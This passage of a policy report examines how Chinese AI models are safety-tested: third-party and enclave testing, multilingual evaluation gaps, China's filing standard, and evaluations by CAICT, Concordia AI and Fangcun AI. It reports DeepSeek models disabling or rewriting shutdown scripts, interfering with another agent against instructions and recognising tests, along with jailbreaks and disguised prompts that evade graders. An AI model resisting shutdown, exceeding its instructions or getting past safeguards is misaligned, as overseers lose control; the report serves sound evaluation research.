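Singapore is the country usually suggested as a third party to test Chinese models. It has an AI safety institute, belongs to the international network, trades heavily with both the US and China, and has many testers who read Chinese. A Chinese developer could give the institute API access for two weeks, and the institute could publish a summary and keep the raw results. To meet China's demand for reciprocity, the institute could run the same tests on an American model.

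Singapore would find it hard to stay neutral. The White House was drafting plans in August to make countries choose between the American and Chinese AI camps, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), citing Reuters. Beijing would ask what Singapore shares with the other members of the network. Its reversal of the Manus sale showed that it still claims control over companies that move from China to Singapore. The institute would also need difficult tests of cyberattack and biology capabilities. Some of the best belong to the American and British governments, which might not let them be run on a Chinese company's servers.

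Britain has stronger testers than Singapore, and it has held an intergovernmental dialogue on AI with China, which AI Safety in China described as the first between the two countries. But UK AISI has tested models jointly with its American counterpart, and Britain is a close intelligence ally of the United States. A Chinese company can more easily defend a test by Singapore to people at home, at least if it is an ordinary API test, which needs no agreement between Washington and Beijing.

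#### Testing inside China under agreed rules

The audit agreement suggests how this could work. Foreign testers would travel to Hong Kong or the mainland, choose the tests themselves, run them on the developer's machines and leave with an agreed set of results. But such a visit would still carry risks under China's espionage law, and a foreign official measuring a model's hacking ability would alarm China more than an accountant reading sales records.

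A second form of cooperation would not give foreign testers access to the model. According to Graylin and colleagues, several people at the Shanghai conference favoured shared sets of tests, with each country accepting the other's results. One precedent they raised was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies adopted common rules for avoiding collisions while remaining adversaries. Several also supported an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

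Mutual recognition requires some way to check the other side's work, and open weights provide one. A Chinese institution could run the agreed tests before release and record the scores with a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. Once the developer published the weights, foreign testers could confirm the fingerprint and repeat the tests. If the scores differed widely, the institution must have made a mistake or misreported. This check would come too late to stop a bad release, but if the scores matched over a few releases, foreigners would have a reason to believe the next pre-release result. The method would not work for Alibaba's closed models or for a helpful-only version that the developer never publishes.

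#### Software that hides the model and the questions

The developer wants to protect its weights and the tester wants to protect its questions. A secure enclave, a protected area inside a processor, can in principle do both. It encrypts whatever it is working on, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. A test would run in five steps:

1. The two sides agree on a program that puts the questions to the model, grades the answers and releases only the scores.
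2. They load it into the enclave, and the chip issues a signed statement of exactly which program is running.
3. Each side checks the statement against the program it approved.
4. The developer sends its weights and the tester sends its questions, both encrypted so that only that program can open them.
5. The program runs the test, releases the scores and deletes everything else.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing data without seeing it, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and UK AISI. The pilot used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a public set of biology questions, so it showed that the steps work together but not that they would work for a frontier model. NIST reports that CAISI has since signed a research agreement with OpenMined.

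The first obstacle for the United States and China is that both sides have to trust the company that made the chip, and the leading makers of suitable processors are American. In July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in a chip it sold to China. American testers would be at least as wary of a Chinese chip. That year researchers also showed that someone with physical access to a server could use cheap equipment to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves.

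The location of the server therefore matters. If it is in Beijing, the weights stay in China, but the developer has physical access to the machine that holds the tester's questions. If it is in Singapore, the questions are safer, but the developer has to send its weights abroad and, under China's export rules, must now register the transfer. The Chinese developer would probably accept only Beijing, and a foreign government would probably agree to that only if it left out its most sensitive questions.

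Even a perfect enclave would limit the tester to questions written in advance. The experts who found UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, by contrast, could adapt their attacks as they went. Fixed questions are better suited to measuring what a helpful-only model knows about viruses than to finding ways around a model's safeguards.

The enclave also does not control how governments use the score. A developer that fears sanctions will still fear the result, however well the software hides its weights. Only a commitment limiting how governments may use test results would help, such as an American promise not to cite a voluntary test as grounds for a listing. Chinese participants at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour agreements, and a later administration or Congress could withdraw such a promise. Washington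 could try the idea on a small scale by making the promise for one company and one model.

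## Language and cultural gaps in safety testing

A foreign tester who gets past the legal and political obstacles still has to understand the model's answers. Most published safety tests are in English. To test a model in Chinese, a tester usually translates an English question set and collects the answers. There are too many answers for people to read, so another AI model usually grades them, and each of these steps can change the result.

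### How one question can go wrong

Translating a safety test can remove the words that show a user means harm. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how government testers translated a question about forging handwriting into Malay. The translation asked the model to "copy" the handwriting, which sounds innocent, and this affected the answer. A Chinese translator could make the same mistake by using *mofang* (to imitate, as children do when they learn calligraphy) instead of *weizao* (to forge). If the model then helped, the tester would record a failure even though the model had done nothing wrong.

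Even with the right word, the model may answer differently in Chinese, perhaps because its developer used mainly English examples to teach it to refuse. The tester wants to measure this difference. In the government exercise, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers, not from the graders' judgement.

The automatic grader may then misread the answer. A common failure is a reply that warns that forgery is illegal but also explains how to do it. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The model said the hair needed its root and proper storage, and recommended a lawyer. The automatic grader accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human grader rejected it because it helped the user.

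Limits on answer length also affect safety results. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) explains that non-English scripts need more tokens, the units in which a model writes, so a fixed limit cuts off more of those answers. A cut-off answer looks less harmful than the full one.

Finally, a question may not fit the country where it is used. In China a company's seal often carries more weight than a signature, so a fraudster may care more about copying a seal, which an English question set is unlikely to cover. The Canadian team that graded Cantonese answers in the government exercise had a similar problem with a question about violating the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which no longer tested anything because the copyright had expired in Canada.

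### Results of testing in Chinese

Singapore led that exercise, in which nine members of the international network of AI safety institutes put up to 699 questions in each of ten languages to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. People judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result, and both models protected privacy better in some other languages than in English.

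In Mandarin, the models were weakest against attempts to override their instructions, with about two-thirds of those answers judged acceptable. The automatic grader's judgments differed from people's on 10.6% of Mandarin answers. An error rate that high could hide a modest gap between Chinese and English results, or create a false one. Neither model was Chinese and the results come from a single run, so the exercise is better evidence about testing methods than about Chinese models.

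The network's next exercise covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks per language involving fraud and leaks of private information. The testers found no consistent pattern across languages. Automatic graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human graders. Translation also broke some tasks, for example when a name changed in the instructions but not in the tool the agent had to use.

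MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, has a Chinese version of its AILuminate safety test. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades 15 systems, three as "Very Good", ten as "Good" and two as "Fair". The grades are relative to two small open-weight models, so "Good" means about as safe as those models. MLCommons calls this version a demonstration and anonymises the scores, so readers cannot use it to choose between DeepSeek and Qwen. MLCommons left out Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS, xAI's Grok 3 and an Nvidia model because their providers forbade benchmarking or asked it to omit their results.

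Chinese researchers have written tests in Chinese from the start. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used CHiSafetyBench, which researchers at the state-owned telecom operator China Unicom built around a Chinese government standard. The benchmark covers discrimination, violation of values, commercial violations, infringement of rights, and requirements for specific services. On multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 71% and V3 84%, compared with 91% for the best model, an older version of Alibaba's Qwen. When the researchers asked risky questions directly, R1 refused 68% and V3 60%. But R1 gave no harmful answers, and V3 gave them in 0.43% of cases.

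Zhang and colleagues also cite an English test by a Cisco subsidiary and the University of Pennsylvania, in which R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. R1 probably appeared less safe in English than in Chinese because the American researchers used an automated method to get past its refusals, rather than because of the language itself.

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a newer Chinese benchmark by writing 538 plain questions and statements and turning them into 8,877 disguised ones. They tested Qwen3.5, Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M2.5 with step-by-step reasoning turned off and no outside filters. The models gave unsafe answers to 0.93% to 3.35% of the plain prompts and 11.68% to 30.05% of the disguised ones. Qwen had the lowest rate in both groups.

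One disguise was the acrostic, an old device in Chinese poetry that hides a message in the first characters of successive lines. Prompts that asked models to extract a hidden answer this way produced unsafe responses 91% of the time, and none of the seven automatic graders caught more than 26% of those responses. Across all the disguised prompts, the best grader caught 64% of the unsafe answers and the worst caught 23%. A foreign tester who relied on one of these graders would have missed at least a third of the unsafe answers.

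Yang and colleagues did not ask the same questions in English, so they can't show that these models are less safe in Chinese than in English. They also use a strict standard, counting a response as unsafe when a model translates a French sentence praising smoking without adding a warning.

The little direct evidence on the effect of language alone suggests that it is small. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) took 190 harmful requests and compared translating one part of each into Chinese or Spanish with translating another part. For DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the choice of part changed the refusal rate by about five percentage points in three of four comparisons and by half a point in the fourth. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The study did not compare fully English requests with fully Chinese ones, where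 the effect might be larger.

### Political answers in two languages

Language makes a much larger difference to political answers. For its September 2025 report on DeepSeek, CAISI asked models 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. It measured how often they agreed with Communist Party narratives that it considered misleading. DeepSeek V3.1 did so 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

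CAISI repeated the test on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a different, larger set of questions, so the results are not comparable with those for DeepSeek. The model agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An English-only test would have missed most of this agreement.

American models' answers also change with the language of the prompt. Fortune (2026) describes a study that asked models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found that Chinese prompts increased state-aligned framing in all nine models it tested, Chinese and non-Chinese, by 3.2 to 26.3 percentage points. Testers therefore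 can't assume that the developer put a pro-government slant into a Chinese model's Chinese answers, because the slant may come from the Chinese text the model was trained on.

Refusals on political topics depend more on who made the model than on the language of the prompt. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compared answers to 145 political questions and found that all the models refused more often in Chinese, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was larger. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested this more precisely by writing requests for help with lawful political activity and changing only the city names and the word for the government. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the request concerned Beijing or Shanghai than when it concerned Washington or an invented town.

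Liu and colleagues also found that Chinese models avoided political requests differently in the two languages. In Chinese, they shifted from refusing outright towards deflecting. A grader that counts only explicit refusals would therefore underestimate how often these models avoid political questions in Chinese.

### *Anquan* and the disagreement over political content

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In English, AI safety usually means preventing harm from the model, and security means protecting it from attackers, but a Chinese title often doesn't show which is meant. Zhang and colleagues translate the word both ways, rendering the government standard behind CHiSafetyBench as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* but one of its categories as "security requirements for specific services". ChinAI avoids the choice by writing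 "safety/security" in its translations. English usage has shifted too, with Britain renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

A foreigner who reads that a Chinese model has passed an *anquan* assessment can't tell from that word alone whether the assessment covered dangerous abilities, illegal content, data protection or network security. When Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that CAICT had tested GLM-4.6 for "general safety issues", it may have been translating *anquan*, which is broader than the English word "safety".

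Chinese testers count political content as part of *anquan*. Liu and colleagues note that Chinese rules require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. One CHiSafetyBench question concerns sovereignty over Ren'ai Reef, a shoal in the South China Sea that both China and the Philippines claim. Zhang and colleagues marked V3's answer to it as a misjudgement and listed it alongside a failure to recognise the promotion of extremism.

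CAISI also tests answers to political questions, but it marks a model down for repeating the Chinese government's position. CAISI calls this censorship and lists it among possible risks to application developers, consumers and American national security. A model that gives Beijing's view of a territorial dispute could therefore pass the Chinese test and fail the American one. MLCommons's list of hazards does not include political narratives.

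The Chinese view has some merit. Every safety test reflects some society's rules. MLCommons tests for defamation, hate and unqualified advice about elections, and countries set different limits on these. A Chinese company also needs to know whether its product breaks Chinese law. Chinese testers have long complained about bias in foreign tests as well. China Media Project (2025) reports that the makers of C-Eval, a widely used Chinese test of knowledge, accused English-language tests of favouring the domestic knowledge of the places that produce them.

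The American view is stronger for models used outside China. A user in Manila who asks about the reef has no reason to accept the Chinese government's answer as a safety feature, and a foreign government has good reason to want to know when a model gives that answer. But CAISI's choice of narratives is also political, because American officials decide which claims are misleading.

Neither kind of political score measures whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, so combining politics and dangerous capabilities in one safety score is a mistake, whichever government decides which political answers are correct. A foreign tester and a Chinese developer could agree to leave politics out of an early test and still cover hacking, weapons and loss of control.

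### Documents that exist only in Chinese

The leading Chinese developers publish their main technical reports in English, and both Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues wrote in English. The legal and administrative record is mostly in Chinese. It includes regulations, draft standards, local rules and lists of services that have completed filing, the registration that AI services need before public launch. CEIAS, a Central European research institute that studies Asia, counted 611 generative AI services and 306 apps that had completed filing by November 2025. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not the assessments behind them, so translation can't give auditors the material they would most want to read.

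A few small teams do much of the translation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translates government policy. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) lists two recent CSET translations, a draft policy on training datasets and a plan for AI in education. ChinAI translated a CAICT report on AI safety published in Chinese in November 2025. Concordia AI summarises Chinese safety research and policy in its newsletter, and law firms explained October's export rules to their clients in English. These groups cover national policy well, but a provincial rule or a company's post on Chinese social media may never reach English readers.

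A researcher who searched only in English could miss an outside test that a developer had described only in Chinese. This language gap is unlikely to explain the apparent lack of outside testers at DeepSeek and Alibaba, because both have foreign customers to reassure and so have reason to report such tests in English.

### Which tests language limits

Language hardly affects tests of hacking or programming ability, because a grader can check whether a program works without knowing Chinese. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, programming, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and its published results include no test of answers in Chinese. Translating such tests might make them worse, as the broken tools in the agent exercise showed. Language also matters little when testing how much a model knows about biology, since the tester can ask in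 whichever language the model answers best.

Attackers can choose which language to use, so testers have to check safeguards in both English and Chinese, including slang, homophones and hidden messages. A developer might block dangerous biology questions in English but not in Chinese. *CSSBench* (2026) warns that question sets derived from English underrepresent the Chinese phrases that make models refuse harmless requests. Tests on fraud, self-harm, hate speech and legal advice need people who know the language and the country. Tests for deception may need them too, because a Chinese model can write its reasoning in Chinese even when the question is in English.

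These needs are not hard to meet. Singapore and Australia both ran the Mandarin questions in the network's exercise. Australia drew on experts from Data61, part of its national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The network's members translated more than 6,000 prompts for the exercise, and Singapore has made the question sets public, so a tester with two weeks before a release could build on existing questions. CAISI also tests in Chinese.

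An audit requires more Chinese than a test does, because the auditor has to read internal messages, test logs and minutes, and interview engineers who may not want to discuss a failed test in English. Machine translation would help with the reading, but sending the developer's records to a foreign translation service would transfer data abroad. The auditor would therefore need Chinese-speaking staff or a translation model that runs on the developer's own computers. Either would make an audit more expensive but not prevent it. Language cannot explain why UK AISI has not tested a Chinese model's hacking ability before release, or why Chinese developers name so few Chinese testers.

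## Testing by Chinese institutions

One argument is that outside institutions in China already test Chinese models a good deal and officials can hold back a service that fails, but foreigners may miss this because they look for METR or UK AISI in launch documents. A company can't lawfully open a chatbot to the Chinese public until the service has gone through a security assessment and completed filing, while no American law yet requires a test before launch. CAICT, the industry ministry's research body, has tested Chinese models regularly since 2024. Two groups in Beijing, Concordia AI and Fangcun AI, publish results for named models, and in November 2026 Concordia released a test that DeepSeek had paid for.

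Chinese institutions do test a lot, but how much of the gap this closes depends on what they test for, when they test and who sees the results.

### Filing, step by step

The duty to file applies to companies that offer the public a generative AI service with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities". A general chatbot clearly qualifies. The detailed requirements are in GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped to draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It is a recommended standard, so a company could in theory show in another way that its service is safe. But the standard is meant to support filing, and few companies would want to defend an alternative to the regulator.

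The standard defines a service provider as someone who offers generative AI through an interactive or programmable interface. A company that only released weights for download might not count as one. The leading developers also run apps and APIs, so they have to file anyway, but the definition doesn't link the timing of that filing to the release of the weights.

The company first tests its own service. The standard's 2024 predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, was also meant mainly for companies assessing their own services. Staff build a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which they update every week, and a bank of at least 2,000 questions meant to draw out bad answers. They put at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions to the model and judge the answers by hand. They check a second sample of at least 1,000 with keyword filters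 or an automatic classifier.

In each sample, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks listed in the standard. The answers must come straight from the model, so a company can't pass by filtering out bad ones.

Two more question banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, culture, history and heroes, so a model that refuses all questions about China would fail.

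The assessment also covers the company's data and records. Evaluators read at least 4,000 pieces of training data, and 96% of them must be free of illegal or "unhealthy" content. They review training logs and data contracts, and interview the person responsible for intellectual property. In this respect filing is closer to an audit than most American pre-release testing is, although the company may do the assessment itself.

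Officials can then run their own tests, using the standard as a reference. The best description of such tests is from 2024, before the standard existed. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the cyberspace regulator put questions to models from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, many of them about politically sensitive topics and President Xi. The regulator also examined training data and safety procedures.

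A company that misses any of the required results in a part of the assessment is "non-compliant" on that part. The standard attaches no penalty to this, but a service can't open to the public until it has completed filing, so failure in practice means delay. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said in 2024 that the tests had taken months of trial and error. The standard calls for another assessment after an important update, but this one is also done in-house, so officials may never test later versions of a service that has already completed filing.

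### What filing looks for

The standard sets a minimum number of test questions for each kind of risk, which gives a rough measure of its priorities.

| Category | Kinds of risk | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property | 5 | 100 |
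| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy, reputation and health | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 40 |

The first two categories account for three-quarters of the 1,130 questions that the standard assigns. The company can divide the other 870 as it likes.

None of the 31 risks is about cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control. A question about making a nerve agent could go under terrorism or harm to health, but a company can meet the standard without asking its model one. An early draft of the 2024 document did mention "long-term risks" such as AI deception and the production of biological weapons, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American institutes. The first draft of the national standard left these risks out.

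Even if a company added questions about weapons, the pass mark would suit them badly because it applies to all the answers together. If 20 of the 2,000 questions concerned weapons, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, and a model that gave harmful answers to all ten would lose one percentage point. A 10% allowance makes sense for biased or tasteless answers, but even one complete answer about a pathogen could be too many. Filing also reveals little about what a model could do without its refusals.

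Safety in Chinese tests can mean something very different from safety in American ones. In 2024, a laboratory at Fudan University gave ByteDance's chatbot a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 7.1%, according to The Decoder. The laboratory was measuring compliance with Chinese content rules, which OpenAI had no reason to train for, so the scores don't measure how likely each model was to help a terrorist.

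Chinese officials have become more concerned about catastrophic risks. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in September 2026 that the AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks. But SemiAnalysis thinks the government's latest safety framework creates no binding requirements based on what a model can do, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

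Zhang Linghan, a law professor listed among the standard's main drafters, gives a similar account. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, Zhang said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

### CAICT's benchmark

CAICT is freer than the regulator to test for dangerous abilities, because companies join its tests voluntarily. It has evaluated AI systems as a third party since 2018 and recruits participants through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry group it manages. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that companies take part largely because a good score helps them sell their products.

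The AI Safety Benchmark began in April 2024. Its first round covered gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality", and looked for signs of power-seeking or hostility to humanity. Later rounds were narrower. At the end of 2024 CAICT tested 16 models against attacks such as prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a text take control of a model. In early 2025 it published results only on hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

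Jeff Ding compared CAICT's benchmark with two other Chinese safety benchmarks in *Abandoned?*, published in Ding's newsletter ChinAI. Ding found that CAICT published results every quarter, while the other two had gone more than a year without an update. Ding at first also thought CAICT's scope was shrinking, but withdrew that criticism after finding detailed tests of models that write code.

CAICT's July 2025 round of tests covered nine models from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The two high ratings went to models from leading Chinese companies, which suggests that CAICT doesn't simply approve whatever it receives. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output tripled under attack, but it didn't name the model. Most of its detailed results don't name the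 models either.

CAICT and the payments company Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes out before it answers. They found that 6% of these passages touched on sensitive categories, and CAICT called this a new type of content security risk. An American tester would read the same passages mainly for signs of deception.

For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register and planned to run the tests in June and July. It promised to issue certificates and publicise the results, though none seem to have reached the public by early December. The round has five parts:

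- the safety of models themselves, including those that write code
- platforms for developing models
- applications, such as AI smartphones
- the use of AI agents for security testing
- AI infrastructure, including how much coding an AI does on its own.

Ding's selection from the list includes nothing on weapons or loss of control. The benchmark that CAICT extended in February 2026 covers these risks, but it isn't clear how many companies have submitted a flagship model to those tests. Registration is also a weakness, because a company can hold back a model it expects to do badly.

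CAICT could test a model before release if the company asked, and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that this happened with GLM-4.6. CAICT's schedule doesn't encourage this, because it tests for two months in summer, and a release date will fall at the right time only by chance. CnAISDA doesn't test models.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers the four risks that the filing leaves out: cyberattack, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. For each model, it uses one group of benchmarks to measure ability, such as knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, and another to measure safety, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests. It then combines the scores into a risk index, which rates very capable models with weak safeguards worst.

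The first report, on the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 Chinese and foreign developers by name. The biological risk index of Tencent's Hunyuan models had risen steeply. The cyber, biological and chemical risks of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models had peaked and then fallen. On a test using 31 jailbreak methods, only 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100, and only the Claude and GPT families stayed above that mark across all the tests.

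In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control had stagnated. On 19 July it launched version 2.0 of the platform at the Shanghai AI conference, and announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These indices can rise because models become more capable or because their safeguards get worse. Misuse safeguards had recently improved, so greater capability is the likelier cause of the rise in cyber, biological and chemical risk. The new version may also score models differently, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

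The platform tests models that are already public, so it can warn users and show developers what to fix next, but it can't delay a release.

### Fangcun AI's test of DeepSeek

Fangcun AI's October test of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 was narrower and deeper. Its 34 evaluations examined how the model behaves as an agent, including whether it exceeds its instructions, evades human oversight or improperly influences people. The earlier DeepSeek V4 models did worse than V4.1 Flash-1017 in several tests, including scenarios that give a model dangerous tools or tempt it to blackmail someone.

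But the new model disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests in which it was warned of a shutdown. When it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown, the figure was 2%. In one long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions forbade it to interfere. Fangcun's researchers thought that the drive to finish a job could still override caution. The drop to 2% supports that explanation over the more alarming one, a wish to survive, since a model determined to survive would have less reason to obey an instruction to allow shutdown.

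Fangcun was independent of DeepSeek but has commercial interests. Its leaders told the Global Times that alignment during training isn't enough and that models in use also need external monitoring and protection, for which the company plans to develop products. It has also worked for Tencent, a DeepSeek competitor. Neither fact makes the results wrong. Li Xiaojian, Fangcun's chief executive, said the problems were common to large models and not specific to DeepSeek.

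V4.1 Flash-1017 was in wide use before Fangcun finished testing it. According to Fangcun, it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, in the week after its release. Customers there processed about 33.6 trillion tokens with it that week.

### Tests that developers commission

Until 26 November 2026, when Concordia AI published its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, there was little evidence that a Chinese developer would hire an outsider to look for catastrophic risks. DeepSeek commissioned the work, agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and had no power to review, revise or veto the findings. Concordia designed the tests, which covered cyberattack, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6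 Sol.

Concordia found the model less dangerous in all five areas than the best open and closed models. The model could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might make laboratory problems easier to solve. Its attempts at covert manipulation had become easier to spot.

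The results on safeguards were less reassuring. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, the protections that surround a model when it runs as a service, restored between 18 and 47 points. The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant tests without guardrails and in 12% with them. The 40% figure is the relevant one for people who download the weights.

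Concordia's 40% is close to Fangcun's 39%, though the two groups tested different models. Both warned that the models often seemed to recognise they were being tested. A Fudan University study published the same week found this ability in leading Chinese and Western models, including DeepSeek's and Meta's, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026). The agreement between the two figures is therefore weaker evidence than it looks about how DeepSeek's models would behave in ordinary use.

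DeepSeek's commission comes close to disproving the claim that Chinese developers have too little incentive to pay for outside testing. No Chinese rule on frontier risk required it, and DeepSeek let Concordia publish unflattering results. It falls short because Concordia's report appeared more than three months after the model. The testers also had only API access and no helpful-only version, so they may have underestimated some abilities, although they checked the logs for refusals. DeepSeek also gave up less than OpenAI would by promising not to interfere, because anyone can test a public API and publish the results, as Fangcun had just done.

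Other Chinese developers besides DeepSeek have also used outside evaluators. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, which cites the South China Morning Post, reports that Z.ai worked with Concordia in September to examine the risks of its open-weight models. Tencent had Fangcun and Alice, an Israeli-American start-up, review its Hy4 model.

Tencent, a leading Chinese developer, invited Alice, a partly American company, to examine its model, which is hard to reconcile with the explanations based on Chinese law and on rivalry with the United States. The press accounts do not make clear whether either review took place before release. If Alice reviewed Hy4 before release, it would be the first known case of a major Chinese developer giving a foreign tester access to an unreleased model.

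### How the testers compare

| Testing | Independent of the developer? | Independent of the state? | Before release? | Covers catastrophic risks? | Publishes results by model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Partly: the company tests itself, and officials can test too | No | Yes, before a public service opens | No | No, only the names of services |
| CAICT's benchmark | Mostly: companies choose to take part | No | At least once, according to Z.ai | Partly, since February 2026 | Seldom |
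| Concordia AI's platform | Yes, though it also consults for developers | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Concordia AI's test for DeepSeek | Paid by DeepSeek, which had no veto | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fangcun AI's test of DeepSeek | Yes | Mostly | No | Partly: mainly loss of control | Yes |

The argument that Chinese models are already tested by others is strong for political and social content, which filing covers before launch. For hacking, weapons and loss of control, it depends on unpublished work by CAICT. A CAICT test could lead a company to fix or delay a model without anyone abroad hearing of it. Chinese rules don't favour publicity, and Colville notes that companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, as in the United States. But a customer deciding whether to rely on DeepSeek can't use a secret test result.

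"Mostly" in the table's third column covers several kinds of dependence. Concordia and Fangcun aren't government bodies, but Concordia has run a joint project with CAICT, and Fangcun's core members come from Tsinghua, a state university. Both need the tolerance of officials who want Chinese AI to succeed. Both still published the finding that a well-known Chinese model resists being shut down, a kind of result that a tester without independence would be tempted to bury. Neither group's published work shows whether it could be as frank about a model's political answers.

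State testing and paid testing also happen outside China. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged in late 2025 that external reviews across the industry, including those of American companies, were "far from independent".

Concordia AI also has some standing outside China. In 2026 the European AI Office chose it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on what qualifications outside evaluators of the most powerful models should have. This suggests that a Chinese developer could satisfy at least some foreign regulators by using a Beijing-based tester, though the invitation wasn't an accreditation.

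The next time DeepSeek commissions Concordia to test a model, it could allow pre-deployment testing by providing the same API access a few weeks before launch. Export rules and language would not prevent this, because the model would stay in China and the testers would read Chinese. DeepSeek would have to accept a short delay and the risk that Concordia would find a problem that needed fixing.

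## What Chinese safety frameworks say about outside audits

No Chinese rule required DeepSeek to hire Concordia AI or specified when to do so. But Chinese institutions have published several documents on how developers should manage dangerous models, some of which give outside auditors a role. The most detailed is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia released in July 2025 and updated to version 2.0 in July 2026. That November, eight people from Concordia and Z.ai published a companion document adapting it to open-weight models, Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

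*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the proposed framework as an example for developers to adopt, and no rule requires them to follow it.

### How the framework sorts models

In the framework's six stages, a developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds for them, analyses the model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, reduces it where necessary, and sets up governance to make sure the other stages are carried out.

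AI45Lab's web page *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* lists four kinds of risk. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders. Loss of control occurs when a model escapes or undermines human oversight. Accidents come from mistakes by operators or models in critical infrastructure. Systemic risks arise when AI spreads faster than institutions can adapt.

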